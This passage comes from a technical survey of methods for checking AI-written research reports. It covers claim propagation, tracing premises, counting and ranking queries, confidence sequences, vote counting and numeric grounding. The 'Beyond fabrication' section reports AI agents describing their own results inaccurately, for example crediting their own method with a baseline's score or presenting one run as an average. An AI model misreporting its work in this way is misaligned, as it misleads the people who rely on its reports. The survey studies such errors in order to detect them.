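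Many checkers don't separate what a source reports from what is inferred from it. Under the judge's instructions in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a sentence is fully supported if the web page states it directly or if a reader could reasonably infer it from several points on the page. Both cases get the same label, so a reader can't tell which sentences depend on the judge's opinion of an inference.

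### The Thomson factuality reward

The developers of *Thomson*, whose report appeared in August 2026, built a version of the two-part check into a training reward.

A language model extracts claims from whole paragraphs, and a program adds neighbouring sentences to any short paragraph for context. In a single call, the model selects the claims, rewrites them to make sense on their own, and splits them. Extraction takes a lot of compute, so the other rewards that need claims, such as the relevance reward, reuse the same list.

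The program then fetches the documents cited in the paragraph that a claim came from. If the paragraph has no citations, the program labels all its claims "uncited". Otherwise a judge model compares the claims with the documents, one chunk of text at a time, until it reaches a verdict of entailed, partial, irrelevant or contradicting. A claim that none of the evidence supports is also labeled "uncited".

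A claim labelled "uncited" or "irrelevant" may still follow from claims that have already passed, so a second judge checks whether those claims imply it, singly or jointly. If they do, the program changes its label to "entailed". The developers call this step claim propagation.

Finally, the program averages the weights of all the labels, from 1 for entailed through 0.5 for partial, 0.1 for uncited and 0.05 for irrelevant to 0 for contradicting. A promoted claim gets the full 1. (A claim with no citation scores slightly more than one with an irrelevant citation, which matters for what a model learns from the reward.)

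Suppose one paragraph of a research report gives the results of R1, R4, R6 and R7, each with its citation, and another reads "Most trials find that A outperforms B" with no citation. The four findings pass and score 1.0 each. The sentence about most trials is initially labelled "uncited" and scores 0.1, so without the second judgement the text would score (4 × 1.0 + 0.1)/5 = 0.82. If the second judge decides that the four findings jointly imply the sentence, the text's score rises to 1.

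The same sentence may score differently if it stands beside its citations. The first judge then compares it with the reports, and if the reports fall into different chunks, the judge may be given only R1 and label the sentence "partial", or only R2 and label it "contradicting". Neither label leads to a second judgement, so the sentence could score 0.5 or 0 beside its citations and 1 in a paragraph of its own. It would be more consistent to send every claim that joins several findings to the second judge, whatever label the first judge gives it.

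The developers added propagation because, while testing the evaluation version of the metric, they noticed that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim, and they did not want to require the same citation each time. A judge that recognises repetition well may be worse at deciding whether a set of trials amounts to a majority. Promotion also affects a minority of claims. At the start of the first stage of reinforcement learning, directly entailed, uncited and irrelevant claims made up about 79 per cent of the total, leaving about a fifth for partial, contradicted and promoted claims together. The promoted share shrank slightly during training.

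The developers trained only the smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small, on this reward. In the first stage, they used the reward only on tasks where the model writes the final report from material already gathered. In the second stage, they used it on complete research runs. For the large model, they scored several candidate summaries and reports with the evaluation version of a related judge, which gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.

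### Finding the premises in the report

Before a checker can test an inference, it has to recognise that a sentence is one and find the findings behind it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level research reports, sort claims by where their support lies:

| Type | Where the support lies | Checked against sources |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a citation in the same sentence | yes |
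| B | In a citation elsewhere in the same section | yes |
| C | In a citation in an earlier section | yes |
| D | In the report itself, which the sentence recaps | no |
| E | Nowhere, because the claim needs no outside source | no |
| F | Nowhere, although the claim needs a source | no |

For types B and C, a model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence on the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell has a citation. A later sentence says that the greater efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms and has no citation. This claim is type C, so it inherits the citation about efficiency.

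Tracing the dependencies finds much support that a search for citation marks would miss. Human annotators labelled all 728 claims in two reports. Only 62.5 per cent of the claims of types A to C had their own citation, but tracing the dependencies raised the share that the checker could test to about 91 per cent. Sorting claims by type is less reliable. The model that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use scored 67.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, when it had to pick one of the six types, and 79 when it only had to separate types A to C from the rest.

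An inherited citation points to the source of a premise, but the claim about land is an inference from that premise. A paper on solar cells may report the efficiency and never mention land. DEER's strict rule requires the source to contain the core facts of the claim directly, so the claim about land would fail even if the reasoning is sound. A checker that separated the two steps would confirm the efficiency in the paper and then assess whether higher efficiency implies less land.

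Type E causes the opposite problem, because Han and colleagues exempt it from checking even though it covers statements derived within the report as well as common knowledge. One of their measures of a report's information content also counts claims of types D and E along with the supported ones. It's hard to predict which type a model would choose for "most trials find that A outperforms B". If it chose C, the sentence would inherit up to seven citations. If it chose D or E, a miscounted majority would go unchecked and add to the report's score. The obvious change is to keep exempting type E from checks against outside sources but send the derived statements to a judge that checks inferences, as the Thomson developers do with uncited statements.

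### Finding the premises in the agent's notes

Sometimes a report leaves out the individual findings. An agent may take notes on seven trials and then publish only a sentence about what most of them found. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a checker for texts that a model writes in several steps. The checker needs a record of every intermediate text and of which texts the model used to write each one, including the final text.

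Their example is a claim that a company bought two startups in one year as part of its expansion into healthcare. One intermediate summary covers the first purchase, another the second, and a third the company's strategy that year. The summaries support the claim only when taken together.

The checker works backwards from the final text. It numbers the sentences in the texts that fed directly into that text and prompts a model to list the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. The program discards any numbers that don't exist, so the model can't invent evidence. A second prompt then produces a verdict: fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. The checker then moves a step closer to the sources and repeats the process. If the claim was fully supported or the verdict was inconclusive, it traces back only the texts that supplied evidence. If the claim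 was not fully supported, it traces back all the texts it just examined, in case it missed something. It stops when it reaches the source text, runs out of evidence, or gets a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

If a claim is supported at one level but not at a level nearer the sources, the error is probably in the last texts that supported it. Of the two agents that wrote "five of the seven trials favour A", one misread R2 and the other miscounted. The first agent's notes support the sentence but R2 doesn't, so the error is probably in the notes. The second agent's notes don't support the sentence, so the error is probably in the final text. This only works if reading and counting were separate steps, because an agent that reads seven reports and writes the sentence in one go leaves no notes to check.

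Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on two datasets. The first has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, which a model wrote by summarising each book in pieces and merging the results. The second has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles. People judged whether the source text supported each claim, except where an earlier book dataset already provided the answer.

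| Method | Books, macro-F1 | News, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Retrieving the 15 most similar passages | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all the source text | 61.1 | 49.8 |

The version that stopped after three failures still missed 29 per cent of the unsupported claims about books and 44 per cent of those about news. The version that stopped after one failure missed 13.5 and 10 per cent, but about half the claims it flagged were actually supported. These results all come from older models (VeriTrail used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o), and a current model given all the text at once would probably do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

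Claims about majorities may be harder than either dataset suggests. The model has to pick sentences that strongly imply the claim is true or false, and one contrary trial does not strongly imply that a claim about most trials is false. If the model skips the notes on R2, R3 and R5 and the claim is then judged supported, the checker never opens those three reports.

### Asking the writer to label its inferences

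It would be simpler if the agent marked its own inferences as it wrote. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, using 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a human-written review of the same articles, so the team knew what was in them.

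The researchers gave all 102 articles to NotebookLM, Codex and Claude Code and asked each for a synthesis on ten themes, with a source and page for every claim. Each tool also had to label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or a cross-article inference. Only the last label allowed a tool to reason across articles, and the prompt did not define it. Codex and Claude Code each wrote its own definition into a file of rules, but NotebookLM had none. Two experts then read the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one, and both found the labels unclear.

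Both experts also rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. The expert who had not worked on the original review rated accuracy between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 and insight between 2.3 and 2.5. Al Kalbani and colleagues partly attribute this to their prompt, whose rules on evidence all penalised unsupported statements but never rewarded justified interpretation. They did not run a version without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels helped or hurt.

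Instructions didn't stop the tools from drawing bad inferences either. Under the prompt, they could call something a consensus only if the sources demonstrated it, and they had to end with a ledger listing, for each theme, the sources for and against each claim. NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus", and one expert said all three tools sounded unusually confident on the theme of agreement. Checking inferences requires a ledger like this, but something other than the writer has to do the checking.

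Another part of the study shows that a finding can be verified and still mislead. The same tools built a database with a row and a supporting quotation for each article. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in its source article. Yet the three tools classed between 40 and 79 per cent of the articles that mention the plume only in passing as substantial discussions of it. The same problem could arise in the tutoring example if an eighth document only remarked in its introduction that A outperforms B. A checker could verify the remark, but the document would not be a trial and should not count towards "most trials".

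### The missing premise

A more basic objection is that splitting a claim makes each part easier to verify but does not prevent selective citation. Suppose the agent lists only R1, R4, R6 and R7. All four findings are true, and a judge that sees nothing else may well agree that they imply "most trials find that A outperforms B". The Thomson developers' description of propagation includes no step for checking how many trials there are or whether any found the opposite.

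The four findings don't give the total number of reports. The repair is to make the inference state it:

1. R1, R4, R6 and R7 report that A is ahead.
2. R2, R3 and R5 report that B is ahead.
3. R1 to R7 are all the reports in the source set.
4. Therefore most of the reports in the source set favour A.

The third line is the completeness premise. A judge should refuse the conclusion if that line is missing, just as *CompareDR* tells its checker not to infer missing premises. Requiring the second line forces the agent to show that it has read the three contrary reports, whose results are also needed to check the average. The majority claim alone doesn't depend on the second line, because four out of seven is a majority whatever the other three found.

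But the agent's sentence is about trials, not reports, so it also depends on the premise that each report describes a different trial. That premise is false because R6 and R7 are exceptions.

*ScholarStack* (2026), a system that turns collections of papers into reusable records for research agents, stores conclusions in roughly this form. It stores what each paper states, along with the study's conditions and the location of the sentence, separately from any synthesis across papers. Each synthesis must list the studies considered and mark each piece of evidence as supporting, opposing or limiting. For the tutoring claim, the record would list seven reports, four supporting and three opposing. A checker could then see at once if the list of opposing reports was suspiciously empty.

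Incomplete premises can also make a sound inference look wrong. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined reasoning steps in problems that come with a fixed list of premises. In 230 cases, the premises the writer cited did not entail the conclusion. Given the problem's full list, 191 of those conclusions (83 per cent) did follow. A judge should therefore look for missing premises before calling an inference wrong. Adding missing evidence can also overturn a conclusion, as when a complete list of trials reverses the majority found in a partial one.

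The completeness premise needs its own check, which no trial report can supply. If the source set means the documents that the agent opened, a program can compare the list with the agent's log. If it means every trial of A against B, the checker needs evidence about the search, and the plume study suggests that a search can miss many articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find the articles before giving any tool the full set. The best found 42 of the 102, and all five together found 57 (one tool reported others without naming them). They found 78 per cent of the articles published since 2020 but only 48 per cent of those from 1995 to 2019, so the missing articles were not a random sample. When the researchers logged Codex in to a university library, it found 82. Even that list was incomplete, so a checker should accept "most of the 82 articles found" but withhold support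 from "most articles".

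## Translate the sentence into a count or a ranking

Once a checker has a complete list of sources, it can decide whether most of them favour A by counting. Words such as "most", "all", "none" and "top-ranked" can then be treated as instructions for a calculation. A language model should translate the sentence into a query and read the sources one at a time to supply the values, and ordinary code should do the counting.

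### Why counting needs a query

In *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) compared searching with counting on solar cell papers. They generated 755 questions from templates and computed the answers from 45,441 records of measured devices. Eighty of the questions asked how many papers report a given combination of materials. A small language model given the eight best passages from a search got none of the 80 right, because eight passages cover less than 5 per cent of the papers needed. When the model could also query the device records, it got 40 per cent of the counts right for papers up to 2021 and 42 per cent for later ones.

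The test shows that the query has to perform the right calculation. Even with database access, scores stayed at 14 per cent or below on questions about which of two materials has the higher median efficiency, and by how much. Scores on questions about trends were lower still. Han, Zhou and Yuan trace the failures on trends to the database's lack of a median function. The model used the mean instead, which a few extreme values can shift a long way. The test doesn't show how well a model would extract the records from the papers, because the queries came from the same records as the answers.

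### The six claim types in Evergreen

Evergreen is the most fully developed system of this kind. Lee and colleagues built it at Brown University and Snowflake for AI-written summaries of tables. After the usual splitting and decontextualization, it turns each claim into a formula.

Let $D$ be the collection of items, $t$ one item in it, and $\varphi(t)$ a yes-or-no condition such as "this review is positive". Lee and colleagues distinguish six types of claim:

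| Type | Formula | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | $\exists t \in D: \varphi(t)$ | At least one item meets the condition. | Some reviewers like the chicken salad. |
| Universal | $\forall t \in D: \varphi(t)$ | Every item meets it. | No review mentions vegan options. |
| Cardinal | $\exists_{\geq k}\, t \in D: \varphi(t)$ | At least $k$ items meet it. | At least five vegetarians liked the burgers. |
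| Proportional | $\exists_{\geq \rho}\, t \in D: \varphi(t)$ | At least a share $\rho$ of the items meet it. | At least a tenth of customers had billing problems. |
| Ordinal | $\text{rank}(G_i, \varphi) = r$ | Group $G_i$ comes in place $r$. | This branch ranks first for service. |
| Nested | $Q_1 G: (Q_2\, t \in G: \varphi(t))$ | A claim about groups contains a claim about the items in each group. | Every branch has at least two complaints. |

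In the universal example, the condition is that a review does not mention vegan options. Cardinal and proportional claims can also use "more than", "fewer than" or "exactly", and "most" means a proportion of "more than 0.5". In a nested claim, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ stand for any of the first four quantifiers. In the example, the outer quantifier is "all" and the inner one is "at least two".

For an ordinal claim, the program computes the count or share of items in each group that meet the condition. The rank of a group is then

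$$\text{rank}(G_i, \varphi) = 1 + \text{the number of distinct group values above that of } G_i.$$

To turn a claim about a share into a count, the program multiplies the share by the number of items, so "most of the seven" becomes "at least four".

### One query, step by step

One of the claims that Lee and colleagues tested names the top-ranked McDonald's branch for service. The data are 1,813 reviews of 62 branches in Missouri. A language model receives the claim, a description of the table and the manual for a small query language, and writes a query with five steps:

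1. Filter: a language model reads each review and keeps those that mention service.
2. Label: the model marks each remaining review "yes" if it praises the service and "no" if it doesn't.
3. Group: ordinary code sorts the labels by branch and computes each branch's share of "yes".
4. Rank: the code orders the branches from the highest share to the lowest.
5. Compare: the code looks up the branch named in the claim and checks whether its rank is 1.

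The language model labels one review at a time, so it doesn't have to keep track of 62 percentages. Evergreen combines the first two steps into a single call to save money. If the verdict is wrong, either the query is wrong or the model mislabelled some reviews, and a person can inspect both.

The translation itself could be wrong. Lee and colleagues reviewed every query that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for their test and found each one equivalent to a query they had written by hand. Each of the model's queries took about ten seconds and cost five cents. Weaker models are less dependable. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) had four open models write statements about small tables, with words such as "all", "some" and "most", and then write Python programs to check them. The programs' verdicts matched those of human annotators 91.2 per cent of the time, from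 79.7 per cent for the weakest model to 97.5 per cent for the strongest. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the program had rejected a statement that the annotators judged true. One recurring fault was to treat "most" as "all", so that a single contrary row refuted the statement. A checker with that fault would reject the tutoring claim when it reached R2.

### When the count can stop

Every label requires a call to a language model, so Evergreen stops reading when the remaining items can't change the verdict. If it has read $s$ of $n$ items and $c$ of those $s$ items meet the condition, the final count must lie between $c$ and $c + (n - s)$. It can therefore confirm "at least $k$" once $c \geq k$, and refute it once $c + (n - s) < k$.

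For "most trials find that A outperforms B", let each report be an item and let the condition be that its score difference is above zero. Then $n = 7$ and $k = 4$. Reading the reports in order gives:

| Report | A ahead? | Count so far | Highest possible final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | yes | 1 | 7 |
| R2 | no | 1 | 6 |
| R3 | no | 1 | 5 |
| R4 | yes | 2 | 5 |
| R5 | no | 2 | 4 |
| R6 | yes | 3 | 4 |
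| R7 | yes | 4 | 4 |

The result is four out of seven, and the program can't confirm the claim until it reads R7. If it had read R1, R4, R6 and R7 first, it would have stopped after four reports.

Stopping early can save a lot of money on some claims. When Lee and colleagues switched it off, the cost of a typical claim that could use early stopping rose by a factor of 9.5. Rankings benefit less, because the program needs the full share for every branch before it can rank them.

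### Why repeated peeking needs a confidence sequence

Checking whether most of several thousand reviews are positive is slow with an exact count, because the program may have to read at least half of them. Sampling is faster. If 160 of 200 randomly chosen reviews are positive, the rest are very unlikely to reverse the majority.

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If a program recomputes the interval for the share of positive reviews after each new label, and stops when the whole interval is above one half, it has many chances to stop on a chance run of positive reviews. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes this problem in online experiments, where people watch the results come in and stop when they look significant. Someone who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result, even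 if there is no effect.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey of ordinary size in which respondents chose at random, so there was no real effect to find. The researchers tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The usual test, with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, found an effect at some point in about 35 per cent of the runs. A test designed for repeated checking found one in less than 5 per cent.

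Evergreen avoids the problem with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that are all correct together with a stated probability. If $\mu$ is the true share of items that meet the condition and $[L_s, U_s]$ is the interval after $s$ items, then

$$\Pr(\mu \in [L_s, U_s] \text{ for every } s) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that at least one interval in the series misses the true share. The program can therefore check the interval after every item and stop at any point. It confirms "most" when $L_s$ rises above one half and refutes it when $U_s$ falls below one half. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary one at the same sample size.

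Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, illustrate the saving with an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red. In their example, 61 draws are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most of the balls are green. Evergreen uses their later method, from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

Sampling helps much less with a small source set. With seven reports, 95 per cent confidence and every possible total equally likely at the start, the urn method never reaches a verdict before plain counting does. The guarantee also requires a random reading order, so Evergreen shuffles the items first. For claims that need only a few supporting items, such as "some reviewers like the chicken salad", it reads the most relevant reviews first instead. A deep research agent usually gets its sources in order of relevance,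 so the first 20 search results aren't a random sample of the literature.

### What a true "most" cites

Evergreen gives each verdict a set of citations, which it derives from data provenance, the record of which database rows produced a result. Each item $t$ gets a token, written $p_t$ if the item meets the condition and $\bar{p}_t$ if it doesn't. The system then rewrites the claim's logical formula, replacing "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication, and every false statement with zero. The resulting expression lists the possible justifications.

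"At least four of the seven reports favour A" becomes a sum of 35 products, one for each way of choosing four reports. Only the product for the one true combination is not zero:

$$p_1 \cdot p_4 \cdot p_6 \cdot p_7.$$

The citation for the true claim is R1, R4, R6 and R7. The citation for a true "most" claim therefore lists only supporting items, and only as many as the threshold requires. If six reports had favoured A, the program would have cited the first four it found.

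The citations differ when a "most" claim is false. Suppose R4 had favoured B. After R5, A would be ahead in one report with two left to read, so it could reach three at most. The program would reject the claim and cite R1 as a report in favour and R2 to R5 as reports against. A claim with "exactly" needs both kinds of citation even when it is true. For "exactly four of the seven reports favour A", the program has to cite all seven, because the three contrary reports show that the count is no higher than four.

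Lee and colleagues wanted the smallest set of items that justifies the verdict, which is reasonable for a database with a known number of rows but would mislead in a research report. A reader would see four favourable trials after the word "most" and nothing about the other three, just as if the agent had cited selectively. The simplest remedy is to have the agent write "four of the seven reports" instead of "most", because the citation for that claim includes the contrary results.

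### The evaluation

Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims about six collections, three of Yelp restaurant reviews and three of customer support conversations on Twitter. Each collection had 1,197 to 3,167 items. Some claims came straight from AI-written summaries, and the researchers adapted or wrote the others, so that half were true and half false. The F1 scores below measure how well each system detected the false claims.

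| System | F1 | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evergreen, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $5.05 |
| Evergreen without optimizations, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $15.88 |
| Evergreen, Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 writing its own Python, with Sonnet 4.6 as reader | 0.83 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 judging as much text as fits | 0.81 | $0.95 |

The optimizations made Evergreen 3.1 times cheaper with no loss of quality. Even when the much weaker Qwen3-VL labelled the items, Evergreen scored higher than the best outside baseline and cost 7.0 times less. That baseline can write any program, including one that counts correctly, but it sometimes read only a sample of the items. The last system in the table failed on some claims because the decisive reviews didn't fit in its input.

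Evergreen's advantage in cost is more convincing than its advantage in quality. On plain accuracy, Evergreen with Qwen3-VL beat the best baseline by 0.86 to 0.84, a difference of less than one claim in 32. Evergreen also produced the reference answers, by running hand-written queries with three stronger models voting on each label. One of the researchers checked 104 of those labels without seeing the models' votes and agreed with 98.1 per cent, so the labels are probably sound. But the benchmark assumes Evergreen's formal reading of each claim, so a checker that read a claim differently would lose marks.

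With Claude Opus, Evergreen caught all 16 false claims and wrongly rejected two of the 16 true ones. Lee and colleagues report that even this version made mistakes on close rankings and exact counts, such as the claim that 776 customers had complained about Uber drivers. Small labelling errors can change the result for both kinds of claim. The code adds correctly, but one wrong label in 2,687 is enough to change an exact total.

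Universal claims are fragile for the same reason. The optimized system correctly accepted the claim that no review of one restaurant mentioned vegan options. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, had to label all 1,609 reviews, a false flag became more likely and the verdict flipped. A model that wrongly flags one review in 1,000 has about an 80 per cent chance of flagging at least one among 1,609. A single mistake can also overturn a majority of four in seven, though a few wouldn't change a large majority.

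### What would have to change for a body of studies

Evergreen counts the rows of an existing table, but a research agent has to find its rows first, and most search tools aren't built to find all of them. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) gives the example of asking how many papers in a collection apply to the legal domain. A standard retrieval system missed one paper because its wording differed too much from the question's. Allowing more search steps didn't help, because the system stopped once it had found some evidence.

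Another approach is to convert the whole collection into a database in advance. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) does this and then translates each question into a formal query, which worked substantially better than ordinary retrieval or giving a model the long text. However, the database may lack a category that a later question needs. In the legal example, a system with a fixed list of categories failed because "legal domain" wasn't on the list. Evergreen creates the column it needs after reading the claim, but it has to call a model on each item to fill it in. For a few dozen trial reports, that takes few calls, and a checker should simply read them all.

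Someone also has to decide what the vague words mean. Lee and colleagues gave every system a list of hints, such as "at least 10 per cent" for "common". Their formula for "a mixed bag" requires at least 20 per cent positive and at least 20 per cent negative. The evaluation therefore doesn't test whether a model can choose sensible thresholds. If the agent had written that many trials favour A, four of seven would pass with a threshold of one half and fail with a threshold of two thirds. The checker could report the count and the threshold with the verdict, so that readers can apply a different threshold.

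The yes-or-no label needs the most revision. A review either mentions vegan options or it doesn't, but "finds that A outperforms B" has at least two readings. It could mean that A's pupils scored higher, or that the difference was statistically significant. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of health research, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) insist on the first reading. They point out that phrases like "most studies found" are a form of vote counting, which reviewers often do without realising it, and they call vote counting by statistical significance unacceptable. If two studies estimate exactly the same benefit but only the larger one is significant, a count by significance would record one success and one failure.

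A language model that labels trial reports could easily make this mistake, because authors tend to base their conclusions on statistical significance. The labelling prompt should therefore require the direction of the difference on one outcome chosen in advance. McKenzie and Brennan allow each study only one vote. In their worked example, some studies report a single measure of patients' satisfaction and one reports 11, so a count of results would give that study 11 votes. Evergreen's grouping step could enforce the one-vote rule if the table had a column identifying the study.

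Some studies have no clear direction, so a third label is necessary. *The effect direction plot revisited* gives the hypothetical example of a review of 20 studies, of which eight are positive, one is negative and 11 have conflicting findings. Leaving out the conflicting studies gives eight out of nine in favour (89 per cent), while keeping them in the denominator gives eight out of 20 (40 per cent). "Most studies find a benefit" is true on the first count and false on the second, so the query has to specify how to treat unclear cases.

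Even a correct count may not support the conclusion readers will draw. McKenzie and Brennan use a sign test, which calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each study were equally likely to favour either side. In their example, 10 of 12 studies favour a form of midwife care. The probability is 0.039, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of favourable results is 55 to 95 per cent. For the tutoring count of four out of seven, the interval is about 25 to 84 per cent and the probability is 1, because no split of seven is closer to even. The count is therefore no evidence that A is better.

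A confidence sequence would not show this, because it measures only the uncertainty about reports the program hasn't read yet. Once the program has read all seven, the sequence has narrowed to exactly four sevenths. The sign test treats the seven results as a sample of what such trials might find, so uncertainty remains even after the last report.

Counting also gives B's one-point lead in R2 the same weight as A's eight-point lead in R6, and a trial of 40 pupils the same weight as a trial of 4,000. When the reports give the size of each effect and its margin of error, McKenzie and Brennan prefer a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. For a claim that A is better than B, the query should compute that average, and the checker should count directions only if the reports give nothing more.

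## Split a computed number or a trend into inputs, formula and scope

An average like that may not appear in any of the studies behind it. In the tutoring example, A led by 4 points on average in the four reports from 2020 to 2023, but no report gives a difference of 4. The agent would have been wrong to write "by 8 points on average", even though R6 and R7 both contain an 8. A checker that looks for the figure in the sources can therefore reject a correct average and accept a false one.

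The alternative is to check how the agent got the number. Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867 and died on 4 July 1934, so she died at 66. Three things have to be right for that to hold:

- The inputs are the figures that go into the calculation, here the two dates. A single source can confirm each one.
- The formula turns the inputs into the result. Here it counts completed years. Subtracting 1867 from 1934 gives 67, which is wrong because she died before her birthday.
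- The scope is what the figures cover, including their unit, period and population. It hardly matters for one person's age, but it matters a great deal for a profit margin or a test score.

*VADE* (2026), a system that builds tasks for AI agents from professional sources, uses a similar list. Before a figure can enter a calculation, a worker checks that its entity, period, unit, basis and population match those of the analysis.

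### What a presence check accepts

Searching for the number is much cheaper. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports on what it finds. They score the reports on "numeric grounding", which a program computes without a language model. The program extracts every number from a sentence, list item or table row, converts forms such as "$1.5M" to plain digits, and looks for a match:

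| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, item or row | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence cites nothing | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence cites nothing | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section or in the agent's working notes | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, although the sentence cites another | 0.4 |
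| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, although the sentence cites another | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, but the program could not open the cited sources | 0.1 |
| Nowhere | 0 |

Suppose the seven trial reports contain no numbers except those in the tutoring table, and the agent cites all seven. The incorrect claim "by 8 points on average" scores 1.0. In the correct claim "by 4 points on average since 2020", the 4 scores 0, or 0.5 if the agent worked it out in its notes. The correct claim "by 2 points on average" scores 1.0, but only because R1 reports a difference of 2.

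Jia and colleagues note that a matching number can describe the wrong thing, as when a report says revenue grew 15 per cent but cites a source in which the number of users grew 15 per cent. They therefore add a second score, for which a language model judges whether each source supports the claim. This catches the revenue error but doesn't help with averages, because the model checks one source at a time and the claim gets the best verdict from any single source.

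The two scores can diverge widely. On a collection of papers about AI agents, Nomad's reports scored 65.9 for numeric grounding and those of OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 64.7. On the second measure, Nomad scored 45.5 and o3-deep-research 82.4. (The second measure also covers names, dates and events, so misused numbers can't explain the whole gap.)

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured how often this kind of error occurs. They used a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. A judge model had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity, and commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. Because the benchmark's developers had released every file the agents produced, Alfaqeeh and colleagues could look for the origin of individual numbers.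 They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files give this value for the result the paper describes | 158 |
| The files give this value only for something else | 47 |
| The value is not in the files | 6 |
| The number is a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 were genuine numbers with the wrong description. The share is about four in five after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in those papers. In one case the agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and in another it credited its own method with the baseline's score. One pattern was reporting the result of a single run as the average of several.

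A presence check rejected only 3 of the 53 unsupported results and accepted all 158 supported ones. When the researchers altered numbers slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 87 per cent of the altered values still matched something in the files, because an agent's logs contain so many numbers that nearly any value will appear in them.

Their own checker also compares words. It scores the overlap between the text around a number in the paper and the label on the matching entry in the files, then repeats the search with ten slightly altered values. It certifies the number only if the overlap is high enough and the true value scores higher than all ten altered ones. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were right. However, it certified only about half of the supported results in the sample, so an uncertified number is often correct. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted 95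 per cent of the supported results but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

This checker couldn't certify the tutoring average. It skips whole numbers, because they are mostly counts and years, and it needs at least two significant digits, because shorter numbers match too many unrelated entries. More fundamentally, it can only find a matching copy of a number, not recompute it. The researchers read 14 uncertified numbers from one agent and found that it had calculated some of them while writing and never saved them.

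### Where calculations go wrong

Arithmetic is usually the easy part of recomputing a figure. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models for figures such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021, and graded the formula, the data, the calculation and the answer separately. Most models got more than 70 per cent of the formulas right, but the best system got only about 40 per cent of the final answers right. Economic indicators such as trade and employment were the hardest. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the sources differ in how often they report, what area they cover and how they define a period, which are all questions of scope.

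Even errors labeled "calculation" may have another cause. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) audited the error labels in a financial competition, the FinReason Cup. On one task, the two joint winners had 25 "calculation errors" in total. At least 23 were in cases where the reported value already determined the calculated one, so no arithmetic was needed.

In an example from *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model had to divide a company's operating cash flow of $945 million by its deferred preneed revenue of $1.76 billion. It instead divided by preneed revenue of $16 billion and got a result about nine times too small. Both revenue figures were real and the division was correct. A checker would find the error only by comparing the name of each input with what the formula requires.

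The arithmetic behind a claim is sometimes wrong. *MFMDQwen* (2026), a detector of financial misinformation, accepted the claim that a company's working capital deficit had risen by "approximately 38.33%". The deficit rose from $84,255 to $116,603, an increase of 38.39%, and the benchmark labels the claim false. Many readers would accept 38.33% as approximately right, since it is off by only 0.06 percentage points. A checker has to decide how much rounding to allow before giving a verdict.

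### VeriFin

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a checker for numerical answers about company accounts. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that tags each figure with its accounting concept, period and unit, so a program can look up inputs without interpreting prose.

Take the question of what Apple's total operating expenses were in the 2025 financial year, with an answer from some language model. VeriFin proceeds as follows:

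1. Plan: a language model reads the question and the filing, and lists the metric, the period, the unit, the inputs and the formula.
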